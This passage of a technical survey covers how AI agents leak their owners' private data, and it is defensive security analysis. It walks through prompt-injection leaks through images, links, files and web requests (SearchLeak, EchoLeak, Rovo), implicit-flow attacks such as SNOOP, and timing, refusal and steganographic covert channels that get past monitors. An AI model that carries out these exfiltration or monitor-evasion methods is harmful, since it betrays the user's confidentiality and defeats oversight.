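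Some attacks need a click to deliver the instructions but not to send the data out. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one against Copilot's search tool for businesses. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address, which the browser requested without another click. Email titles can be valuable to an attacker because some contain security codes.

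### What each repair leaves open

The simplest fix is to display every reply as plain text, with no images or clickable links. Many messaging apps turn a bare web address into a link and then fetch a preview, so this feature must be turned off too. Alice could still copy an address into her browser. Plain text also removes useful features, such as charts and links to sources.

The plain-text rule has to apply from the first character. Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser treat Copilot's answers as text, but it took effect only after Copilot had finished writing. SearchLeak exploited this delay, because the browser loaded the image and sent the request while the answer was still appearing on the screen. Varonis therefore recommends cleaning output as the browser displays it.

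Blocking remote content is less restrictive. Alice's software can show formatted text and pictures included in the message, but doesn't load anything from the network. Alice can still click links, and a messaging company's server may still fetch previews. The block also has to work on every device and in every program Alice uses to read the message. If a program offers a button to load the missing images, one click on it is enough to leak data to the attacker.

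Vendors don't always treat remote images as a flaw. In 2025, a researcher reported that hidden instructions could leak data through images in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to the researcher's post, quoted in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Google marked the report as intended behaviour. Google separately listed data theft through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that it was working to fix.

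An image proxy is a server that fetches pictures on Alice's behalf. Reddy and Gujral list a proxy among the defences that can block automatic image requests, but a proxy that simply passes on each request still sends the attacker the full image address, including Alice's account number, even though it hides her device. The Teams service in EchoLeak leaked data this way.

A proxy is safe if the secret can't affect what it fetches. For example, it could download every picture in an incoming email when the email arrives, before the agent reads anything, and show Alice only the stored copies. It would have to refuse any other image address the model wrote. The attacker's server would then receive requests that depend on the email but not on the account number, so V(s, m) = V(s′, m) holds for this part of the attacker's view.

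Domain allowlists, such as Copilot's content security policy, control where the browser sends its first request but not what the receiving server does next. The policy that Ravia published had about 30 distinct entries, some of which covered every site under a domain. One of these entries covered SharePoint's domain, where an attacker could also have a site.

The list also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing stayed available after the Teams route was closed, and SearchLeak used it a year later. Bing's image search fetches a picture from whatever address the request supplies, so it passed the stolen title to the attacker's server. After Microsoft patched SearchLeak, Cato AI Labs, the renamed Aim team, found another attack that sent data out through Bing. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that attack on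 November 15, 2026.

Data can leak through an allowed domain even if the domain doesn't forward requests. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Willison explains that an image request to that domain could submit data to a form, where the attacker could read it. Salesforce's policy for its AI agents still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data from the agent.

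An allowlist is therefore safe only if no service on an allowed domain lets an attacker obtain any part of a request, for example by forwarding or storing it. This is hard to check for a domain with many services, and a safe domain can become unsafe when a company adds a feature or lets a registration lapse. A list of exact image addresses, such as the address of a company logo, would be much easier to check.

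Another fix is to remove links and remote images from the agent's replies. EchoLeak shows that filtering out known link formats is a weak defense, because the attacker needs only one format that the filter misses. A safer filter would parse the reply and rebuild it using only approved elements, such as paragraphs and lists. It would also have to remove buttons. PromptArmor's guide to Cowork warns that Cowork's interactive cards can contain clickable elements that send data to an attacker.

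The filter has to check what the agent writes, because a model can build an address from instructions in ordinary prose. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This removes addresses the attacker wrote in those forms, but not addresses the model builds itself.

Filtering chat replies doesn't stop leaks through files that the agent creates for its owner. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, including the new one that used Bing. In another, Faisal reports, Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link with confidential data in it. The data leaked when Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, even if the owner never opened it. Microsoft fixed this flaw on November 11. The display path therefore includes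 programs that process a file before anyone reads it, and a safe design has to apply the same restrictions to files as to messages. The remaining attack ran code that sent data directly to an outside server, so changing how Copilot displayed its output couldn't have stopped it.

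## Web requests that reveal private data

An agent that sends messages only to Alice may still search the web and open pages for her, and each search or page visit sends a request to an outside server. The agent's tools often make these requests before it replies to her. Restricting output to the owner covers these requests only if the monitor counts every server the agent contacts as a recipient, but then the agent couldn't browse.

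### Secrets in the address

In Alice's example, the model writes her account number into the address of a page on the attacker's site. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, obeys instructions to leak data this way. The test agent automatically previewed any web address in the conversation, and the user asked only for a summary of a page. The researchers put a secret, such as an API key (a password for software), in the model's context. The page told the model to check the connection by requesting another address with the secret in it.

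The researchers hid an instruction to send the secret, either whole or in four pieces, in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was harmless, so a check on what the user saw would have missed the leak.

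Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable, because the model had to keep track of the pieces over several calls. At least one request got out in 60% to 90% of these runs, depending on where the instruction was, compared with 97% to 100% when the model sent the secret whole. But a filter that looks for complete keys would miss a four-character piece. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of split runs, down from 97%. They report only 16% for the first three requests together, which is impossible by their own definition, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

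The test favoured the attacker because it used one small model, a secret in plain view and almost no safety instructions. Newer models resist much better. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried similar instructions on agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the complete secret reached the attacker's server in 0.38% of trials. They counted partial or reworded secrets as failed attacks, so that figure may miss some leaks.

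Products with newer models can still have this flaw. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent that works with a company's Jira tickets and Confluence documents. The user uploaded a guide with a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo added text from tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's site and opened that URL without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it contained the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the attack.

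Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't help, because Rovo kept the tool that opens search results, and that tool accepted any address the model wrote. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on May 23 and published its account more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. The account gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

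Search queries also carry text. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can both search the web and retrieve a company's internal files. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*, an attacker can use such an agent to extract internal data during what looks like an ordinary task.

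Queries can also give secrets away without any attack. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) considers an observer who sees a research agent's web queries in order, but not the original question, the private documents or the search results. The observer must list the private claims that the queries support, either individually or in combination. One query might name a company, the next a supplier's bankruptcy and the next a product launch in March. Together, these unremarkable queries suggest that the company fears a delay. This can happen whenever the agent's later queries depend on what it found in private files.

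### Choosing among pages

A developer can forbid the model from writing its own web addresses. Anthropic did this by limiting Claude's web fetch tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and to links on pages that Claude had already fetched. Willison recounts that in 2026 Ayush Paul found a way to exploit those links.

Paul's website had instructions telling Claude to authenticate itself by navigating letter by letter to its user's profile. The page offered a link for each letter, and when Claude opened one, the site generated a new set of links for the next letter. Claude only followed links that the site provided, but the server's log of these requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting the tool follow links on fetched pages.

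When an agent puts an account number in a web address, it copies the private data into the request, which is called an *explicit flow*. Paul's attack used an *implicit flow*, in which the data determines what the agent does. A filter that checks each request for private data may miss an implicit flow, because a single request for a page ending in "/a" is harmless by itself.

### How much a choice can carry

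The number of bits that leak depends on how many options the agent has and how reliably the attacker can read its choice. Let X be the option the agent means to signal and Y the request the attacker sees. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over every pair of an option x and a request y. The fraction compares how likely the request is after a particular choice with how likely it is overall. If the choice makes no difference, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and nothing leaks. The capacity is the largest value this sum can take.

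If the agent picks one of four links and the attacker always reads the choice correctly, the mutual information is greatest when all four links are equally likely. Each request then has a probability of 1/4 before the agent chooses and is certain once it has made the matching choice, so the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per choice. Sixty-four choices could transmit a 128-bit encryption key. Alice's eight-digit account number would need 14 choices, or eight if the page offered a link for each of the ten digits.

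Errors reduce the capacity. Liang and colleagues found that an attacker could identify the right option out of four with 93.8% accuracy. If the remaining 6.2% falls evenly on the other three options, the capacity is

2 + 0.938 log₂ 0.938 + 0.062 log₂ (0.062 / 3) ≈ 1.57 bits.

A hijacked model would now get all 64 choices right only about 1.7% of the time. But an error-correcting code, which uses extra symbols to repair mistakes, could in principle let an attacker send the key in about 82 choices, though practical codes need somewhat more. The calculation assumes that a hijacked model would encode a key as accurately as the agents in the study picked relevant links, which Liang and colleagues didn't test.

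### SNOOP

Liang and colleagues built an attack called SNOOP that uses such choices to work out what an owner asked and what sort of person the owner is. The attacker runs a website and records which addresses the agent requests there, how often, in what order and when. The attacker can also place a link or pop-up on another page the agent visits, with wording as bland as "For additional references, see". The attacker doesn't know the owner's question or the subject of that page, and can't alter the agent or its model. Unlike a network eavesdropper, the attacker also can't see requests to other sites.

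In their example, the owner asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 among children. While researching immune responses, the agent follows the added link to the attacker's site, which offers one reference on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the second and gets a choice between immune response and pathogenesis (how a disease develops). It chooses immune response. Its requests contain only "/ref/B" and "/ref/B1", but the attacker wrote the options and knows which topic each path stands for.

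Better resistance to prompt injection might not prevent this leak, because the agent can cause it without obeying a hidden command. Opening the most relevant reference is a sensible way to do what its owner asked.

The researchers compared six ways to read an agent's behaviour. In each test, one of four subjects matched what the agent was looking for, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The capacities below assume no errors, and the accuracies cover only trials in which the agent produced a signal.

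| Channel | What the attacker observes | Capacity in bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether a request arrives | 1 | 89.6% |
| Choice | Which of k links the agent opens | log₂ k | 93.8% |
| Count | How many requests it makes, out of k possible counts | log₂ k | 73.5% |
| Sequence | The order in which it opens m pages | log₂ m! | 67.9% |
| Timing | Its delay, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b | 58.6% |
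| Size | How much of a file it downloads, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b | 62.4% |

The choice channel was the most accurate and needed only one request per question. It produced a signal in 98.7% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the size channel, which fails if the agent downloads the whole file. The binary channel was nearly as accurate but needed two rounds to distinguish four subjects.

Offering more links at once doesn't necessarily reveal more. With 16 links, accuracy fell to 50%. If the errors are again evenly spread, each choice carries about 1.05 bits, less than a choice among four links. An attacker therefore learns more from a series of short lists of links, each based on the previous answer.

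SNOOP automates this. It starts with broad subjects and narrows them down, using reference databases and a language model to write the next menu. If the agent keeps ignoring a menu, SNOOP offers it again, then goes back to a broader one, then turns to another part of the agent's task. The attacker's server saves its progress, so it can continue when the agent returns. At the end, a language model reconstructs the owner's question from the links the agent opened.

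### What SNOOP recovered

Liang and colleagues tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. One set of tasks had 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The other had 378 dialogue turns involving 26 user profiles, which listed facts such as where someone lived and their job.

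They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the attacker inferred was right) and recall (how much of the truth the attacker found). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. SNOOP averaged 0.89 for the concepts in StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the facts in user profiles. It needed about six menus per question.

Two controls, run on Codex with GPT-5.5, confirm that the information came from the agent's choices. SNOOP scored 0.81 for StackExchange concepts on this test, which counted every trial without a readable series of choices as zero. When the researchers replaced each real choice with a random one, the score fell to 0.10. A language model that knew only the general subject scored 0.13.

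The headline averages exclude those failures. SNOOP obtained a readable series in 94% of StackExchange trials and 83% of dialogue trials. Scores on the StackExchange questions ranged from 0.63 for technology to 0.93 for finance. The scoring gave half credit for a related but broader or narrower concept, so a high score doesn't mean the attacker recovered every detail.

The researchers also chose where to put the link by running the agents first and seeing which pages they opened early on. They then added the link to about 2,600 of those pages in a stored copy of the web. A real attacker would have to get links onto pages that agents visit, so the study is better evidence of what leaks once an agent finds such a link than of how often agents would find one.

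The owner might not notice the leak. On Codex with GPT-5.5, the answers covered 87% of the concepts in accepted StackExchange answers when SNOOP was running and 93% when it wasn't. The answers were also somewhat longer with SNOOP running, but the owner would have no normal answer to compare them with.

### Why existing defences missed it

Liang and colleagues then tried four defences. Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted before the model reads it. The Firewalls defence cleans up incoming results and strips unnecessary private details from outgoing requests. Task Shield checks whether each tool call serves the owner's task. Costa and colleagues' FIDES uses labels to control where private data can go. None lowered SNOOP's average scores by more than 0.03.

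The first three defences had little to catch because the requests contained no private details and served the owner's task. For FIDES, the researchers labelled the owner's question and private context as confidential and checked outgoing calls against the labels, yet SNOOP still obtained a readable series of choices in 92% of StackExchange trials. A monitor that treated every call made from a confidential context as confidential would have refused nearly all those requests, but the agent couldn't then have done its research. The result therefore applies only to labels in a set-up that permits browsing, and labels might still stop this leak if the owner accepts the loss of web access.

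### Restricting addresses

Lan and colleagues also compared defences against attacks that leak secrets in web addresses, with 30 runs for each defence. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Putting tags around untrusted text made no difference on its own. A domain allowlist, enforced outside the model, blocked every attempt.

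Their attacker used a domain that was not on the list, but Willison describes two products whose lists included domains an attacker could use to receive data. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site that lets anyone set up an address and read the requests sent to it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed the company's own API, so an attacker could give the agent the key to their own Anthropic account and have it upload Alice's files there.

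OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a strict list of trusted sites can produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages, which is kept by a web crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the page.

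This blocks an address that the model has just made up to hold Alice's account number, but the model can still choose among addresses already in the index. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how an attacker could use 36 indexed pages to stand for the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9. An injected instruction would tell the model which page stood for which character. OpenAI acknowledges this trick in its technical paper, and Rehberger still considers the safeguard a significant improvement.

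Each visit to one of 36 pages can carry up to 5.2 bits, so 25 visits could carry a 128-bit key. Rehberger notes that an attacker could use thousands of pages. With 4,096 of them, 11 visits would be enough.

Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, but acknowledges that some data would still leak. An agent that visits each of the 36 pages once can convey up to log₂ 36! ≈ 138 bits through the order of its visits. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker may learn only which pages the agent visited, but that can still reveal up to 36 bits, more than Alice's account number contains. Limiting the total number of visits would reduce the leak more predictably, but it would also end some research early.

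OpenAI applies a related check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a check for information from the conversation that a request would send to a third party. If the check finds any, ChatGPT either shows it to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. Such a check would have little to find if the agent revealed private data through its choice of which public pages to visit.

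Restricting which addresses an agent can open makes browsing less useful. OpenAI's rule stops an agent from automatically opening a page that is too new or obscure to be in the index, or a results page that a site generates for a particular query. Anthropic's rule stops Claude from following a link in an article to the study behind it, unless the user supplies the study's address or a search returns it. Even with this rule, an attacker with several pages in the search results could learn something by seeing which one Claude opens.

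### Fetching the same pages whatever the secret is

An agent can avoid revealing a choice by making it locally instead of through a web request. Rather than request the timetable for Alice's station, her agent could download the timetable for the whole railway and look up her station in that copy. The railway's server would receive the same request wherever she lived. This satisfies noninterference for the contents of the requests, provided that the secret doesn't affect their number or order.

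Opening every page the agent might need, to hide which ones it chooses, suits a timetable better than open-ended research. If each page has four links and the agent needs to go four levels deep, it opens four pages when it follows only the links it chooses. To hide those choices completely, it would have to open 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages.

Liang and colleagues propose a compromise defence called *Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval*. When the agent reaches a page, the defence downloads everything the page links to, whatever the owner asked, and the agent picks from these local copies. If the agent needs something else, the defence mixes the pages it needs with randomly selected ones and requests them all in random order.

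SNOOP's score fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for StackExchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for user profiles. The attacker still found nearly all the true concepts in the questions, with recall of 0.91, but also made many wrong guesses, so precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29.

That is weaker than noninterference because, when the agent asks for more material, the batch always includes the pages it needs, so the probabilities of different batches still depend on the secret. Someone who watched Alice's agent over many sessions might notice that pages about one illness kept coming up while the random ones changed. The researchers didn't report testing the defence against an attacker who had adapted to it in this way.

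The defence needs no extra model calls to choose what to download, but it raised page downloads per StackExchange question from 6.5 to 27.9. Model time rose by about 30%. Websites would also have to serve more than four times as many pages to each agent.

### Browsing before loading secrets

An agent can also browse before it sees the secret, in the same order as Dongol's middle fence. Alice's agent would collect what it needs from the web, then permanently lose its web tools before the monitor let it read her account number. As with that fence, the agent has to start without saved memories that might hold older secrets.

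This protects the account number but not Alice's question, which the agent needs in order to browse. SNOOP's main target was the question. If Alice asks about treatments for a particular illness, the pages her agent opens can reveal the illness even if the agent never reads her medical records.

The order also rules out tasks in which private files determine what to look up. An agent couldn't read a letter from Alice's doctor and then search for the drug it mentions. Nor could it do the research tasks in *MosaicLeaks*, where later web queries may depend on answers from private documents.

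### Using a stored copy of the web

If the agent reads stored copies of pages, the owners of the original websites can't see which pages it chooses. The company that runs the store sees each request and has to be trustworthy, but Alice already relies on a company to run her model. The store must also collect its pages independently of what she asks, because if it downloaded a missing page on demand, the attacker's server would receive that request.

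Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data, limits browsing to cached content so that no live requests leave OpenAI's controlled network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

Willison approves of Lockdown Mode relying on fixed rules rather than on another AI system, which an attacker might also fool. He also argues that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

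With the setting on, search results may be out of date or unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page current in December 2026. ChatGPT can't use Deep Research or Agent Mode, or download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary replies. Someone checking today's train times or share prices would have to turn the setting off for that chat, which allows live web requests again.

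OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and it names connected apps as one remaining risk. In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available, and OpenAI advises them not to let an app write data anywhere unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, the agent from which SNOOP recovered StackExchange questions most accurately.

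## Timing, message size and hidden signals

Suppose Alice's agent writes only to her and makes no web requests, and her software displays its messages without contacting anyone else. An attacker might still learn something from when the agent replies, how long its replies are or which actions the monitor refuses. Noninterference requires all of these to look the same whatever her account number is.

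The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the *confinement problem* in 1973. Metere (2026) summarises it in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*: a program that holds private data must not transmit it openly or signal it through channels "not intended for information transfer at all". Owner-only output addresses open transmission, but a hijacked agent could still signal whether Alice's account number is even or odd by answering her quickly or slowly.

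That delay would be a *covert channel*, which is a way of deliberately signalling data through something not meant to carry it. In a *side channel*, normal operation gives the data away. For example, an agent might take longer to answer Alice simply because she has more bank accounts to check. Training a model to resist prompt injection could prevent the deliberate delay but not the accidental one. (Metere draws the line differently, using "covert" for data hidden in a message's content and "side" for timing and size.)

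What an attacker can learn depends on what they are able to observe:

- An eavesdropper on the network, such as Alice's internet provider, her employer or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, sees the encrypted traffic between her and an agent that runs in the cloud.
- A service that the agent uses sees when calls arrive, and may see refusals.
- Another customer of the company that runs the model may share its processors or stored results with Alice.

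A stranger who can only email Alice usually can't observe these signals, so they are harder to exploit than a remote image. But an eavesdropper may not need to inject anything.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many services stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each transmission. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, makes each message longer by a constant C. If a server sends the words "Your", "balance" and "is" separately, an eavesdropper sees sizes of C + 4, C + 7 and C + 2, and can work out the length of each word.

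Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised agents on company computers.

Here the leak comes from the private message to the owner, Alice. The monitor checks who can read the message, and only Alice can. But the eavesdropper can see the message's size and timing, which can depend on the secret. Stopping the agent from writing to anyone else doesn't prevent this leak.

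### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained three types of classifier to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 versions of the money laundering question for testing.

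Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A classifier that finds every target conversation with no false alarms scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% in this test. In the paper's results table, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's two Nova models (71% and 78%).

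Few real conversations are about money laundering, so the researchers also projected results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one about it. They projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms for 17 models.

The test was too small to support that projection. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would account for that drop. A projected precision of 100% therefore means only that the test produced no false alarms, which is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also point out that an eavesdropper could collect more training data, which improved the classifiers in their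 tests, and watch longer conversations.

The attack recognises a topic the eavesdropper chose in advance. It would probably reveal little about the digits of Alice's account number, because a reply containing 1111 is about as long as one containing 2222. A hijacked agent could reveal the digits by varying its replies on purpose. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) showed in *SkillWatermark* that an attacker who supplies one of the agent's skills can make its private replies signal facts about the owner to an eavesdropper.

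### Traffic from agents

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots. A web search may cause one burst of data for the results and another for the summary, while generating an image causes a pause and then a large download. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that learns these patterns. It identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866, and which of five types of activity the agent was performing with a score of 0.924.

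AgentPrint then used the mix of agents to guess the person's occupation from 12 broad groups. Its top three guesses included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. In a test based on the usage preferences of 49 real people, the success rate was 69.1%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample was small.

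In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later recorded the encrypted traffic between teams of agents and their models on ten types of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software bugs. Their classifier identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. When it used traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team coordinated.

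The researchers also removed every size measurement, leaving features such as timing and burst patterns. Accuracy was still 54% to 59%, compared with 10% for random guessing, so making every message the same size would not hide what the agents were doing.

The experiment favoured the eavesdropper because the agents all used one small model on a local server, without the delays of a real network, and the classifier only had to choose among ten known categories. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained it on teams that coordinated in one way and tested it on teams that coordinated in another. Defenders can use the same techniques. *ANT* (2026) provides traffic from 3,114 agent runs to help organisations recognise what agents are doing on their networks without reading the content.

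### What providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or told 28 providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined to act or had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece of a reply. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had done the same in response to Weiss and colleagues' attack. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, though probably for other reasons, such as reducing the number of transmissions.

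The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which defences worked unusually badly:

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching helped much more with most other models. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

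McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, despite the 92.9% score. Their projections for rare topics help explain why. The classifier scored 93.4% on the same model in their main experiment, but if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target and it had to find a tenth of the targets, about 98% of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms. That share would be lower for an eavesdropper with a shortlist of suspects, and a stronger classifier could also change their judgement.

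### What an outside service can time

If the owner-only rule makes an exception for an outside service, that service can time the agent's calls. In Liang and colleagues' tests of websites that spy on agents, delays were a poor signal because network speeds vary. The website misread 26.1% of the bits, and each attempt took 26.5 seconds. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, each delay carries about 0.37 bits. An agent would need at least 73 delays, or about half an hour, to signal Alice's eight-digit account number. It could send the number far faster by choosing which pages to open.

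The timing of a single message can still reveal information about a secret. In a case from Dongol, Alice approves the exact text of a reply to the attacker, and the monitor lets the agent send that text once. An injected instruction makes the model try to send a secret before the planned reply. The monitor allows this only if the secret matches the approved text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match, so an attacker who can measure when it arrives learns whether the secret equals the reply.

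### Visible refusals

A monitor can reveal a secret by correctly refusing a request. The simplest example is Dongol's Permission Probe case, which involves an internal logging tool. The monitor refuses an injected call only if Alice's private setting is off.

If refusals are hidden, the attacker sees nothing in either case, and Dongol proves that no injected instruction can reveal the setting. If an error message shows the refusal, then

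V(on, m) = nothing and V(off, m) = "refused".

The two views differ, so a single email reveals the setting. A visible counter of rejected requests would have the same effect.

Under owner-only output, a hijacked model can still signal a secret by choosing whether to make a forbidden request, even though the monitor's decision depends on the recipient and not on any secret. In the earlier example, the model attempts a call only if the account number is odd.

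Refusals can also give away much more than one bit. For example, the monitor might block the model's email containing the whole account number but write the rejected message to a log that outsiders can read. Dongol advises keeping refusals from revealing the arguments of a request. In Permission Probe, though, the refusal alone reveals the setting, so the monitor has to hide the refusal itself too.

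An attacker who can see the calls that the monitor allows can learn a secret even when refusals are hidden. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent may fetch one approved newsletter page and no others. An injected instruction tells it to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor silently blocks the forbidden page, but the attacker can tell whether the secret is 0 by whether the newsletter request went out. A strict owner-only rule prevents this by blocking both requests.

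### Sharing a computer with other customers

Companies that run language models often store, or *cache*, earlier results to save work. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the system can reuse part of the calculation and answer faster. McDonald and Bar Or describe research by Zheng and colleagues in which an attacker shares a machine with other customers, sends guesses at their prompts and times the answers. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. Some caches also match prompts with similar meanings, which can reveal roughly what another customer asked.

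If a cache matches prompts from the beginning, the attacker has to guess everything before the secret. This is easier if every customer's prompt starts with the same instructions. A provider could prevent the attack by giving each customer a separate cache, but it would then have to repeat some work.

Programs that share a processor can also affect each other's speed. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents that gives out processor time on a fixed schedule, so that programs have less opportunity to signal through delays. The system also pads outgoing messages and controls their timing. An owner-only rule can't prevent leaks through caches or processors, because they happen while the model is still working, before the monitor has any message to check.

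### Data hidden in ordinary text

An agent can also hide data inside a message that looks normal. It could insert characters that take up no space on the screen, replace a Latin "o" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or vary the number of spaces between words. It could also choose between synonyms, with "big" standing for 0 and "large" for 1. Twenty-seven such choices would be enough to encode Alice's account number.

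Hidden characters do no harm if only Alice ever sees the text, because she is allowed to know her account number. But suppose she asks for a summary of the attacker's email, finds it accurate and pastes it into her reply. The attacker can then extract her account number from the hidden characters, even though she read every word of the summary and didn't see the number. The same could happen if she posts the summary on a public page or sends it to a colleague who posts it. The monitor can't block the text when she sends it, because she uses her own email program.

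The agent's text can carry hidden data, so it needs cleaning before it reaches the owner. Removing invisible characters and replacing lookalike letters is fairly easy and usually doesn't change what the owner sees, though it can damage text in languages that need those characters. Data hidden in word choice is harder to remove because the words themselves are normal. Metere notes that statistical tests provably cannot detect some methods of hiding data in text, and concludes that a defence should destroy hidden data instead of looking for it. One way is to pick one word from each group of synonyms and always use it in place of the others. Another is to have a separate model rephrase the whole message.

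Metere tested the synonym method in 40 trials on each of four kinds of signal, including synonym choice and the choice between active and passive sentences. Without it, the receiver recovered almost everything. With it, the receiver was right 51.6% of the time, which is close to guessing. But the method only works for the alternatives on its list, and no list can cover every way to phrase a sentence. Having a second model rephrase the text covers far more, but it takes time and costs money, and instructions hidden in the text could hijack that model too. Metere didn't include rephrasing in the measurements.

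### Metere's egress monitor

These cleaning steps are part of a larger monitor that Metere described in May 2026. The monitor checks everything an agent sends out, including text, images and sound. Metere, the paper's only author, works for a company called Enclawed and designed both the monitor and the 15 attacks used to test it. The results cover only those attacks, and an independent attacker might find others that work.

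By default, the monitor blocks obvious passwords and keys, and otherwise makes only changes considered harmless, such as removing invisible characters. In 20 trials of each type of attack, this eliminated signals that used invisible characters, lookalike letters or the order of items in structured data. The monitor flagged all signals that used spaces, punctuation, synonyms or long encoded strings, but let them through intact. With every defence switched on, the measured leak fell to zero for all text attacks, but this stricter setting can also rewrite or block legitimate messages, such as a long piece of code or a carefully formatted table.

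One image signal remained even under the strictest setting: an agent can vary the average brightness from one picture to the next. Giving every picture the same brightness would ruin them, so the monitor rounds each picture's average brightness to the nearest of eight levels. This limits the signal to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per picture.

### Fixed schedules

The monitor also tries to stop an agent from signalling through the time between messages. Adding a random delay makes the signal less reliable but doesn't eliminate it. Rounding each sending time to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the channel open in Metere's test. Releasing queued messages at a constant rate reduced the measured leak to zero, because the receiver saw the same interval whatever the agent was trying to signal.

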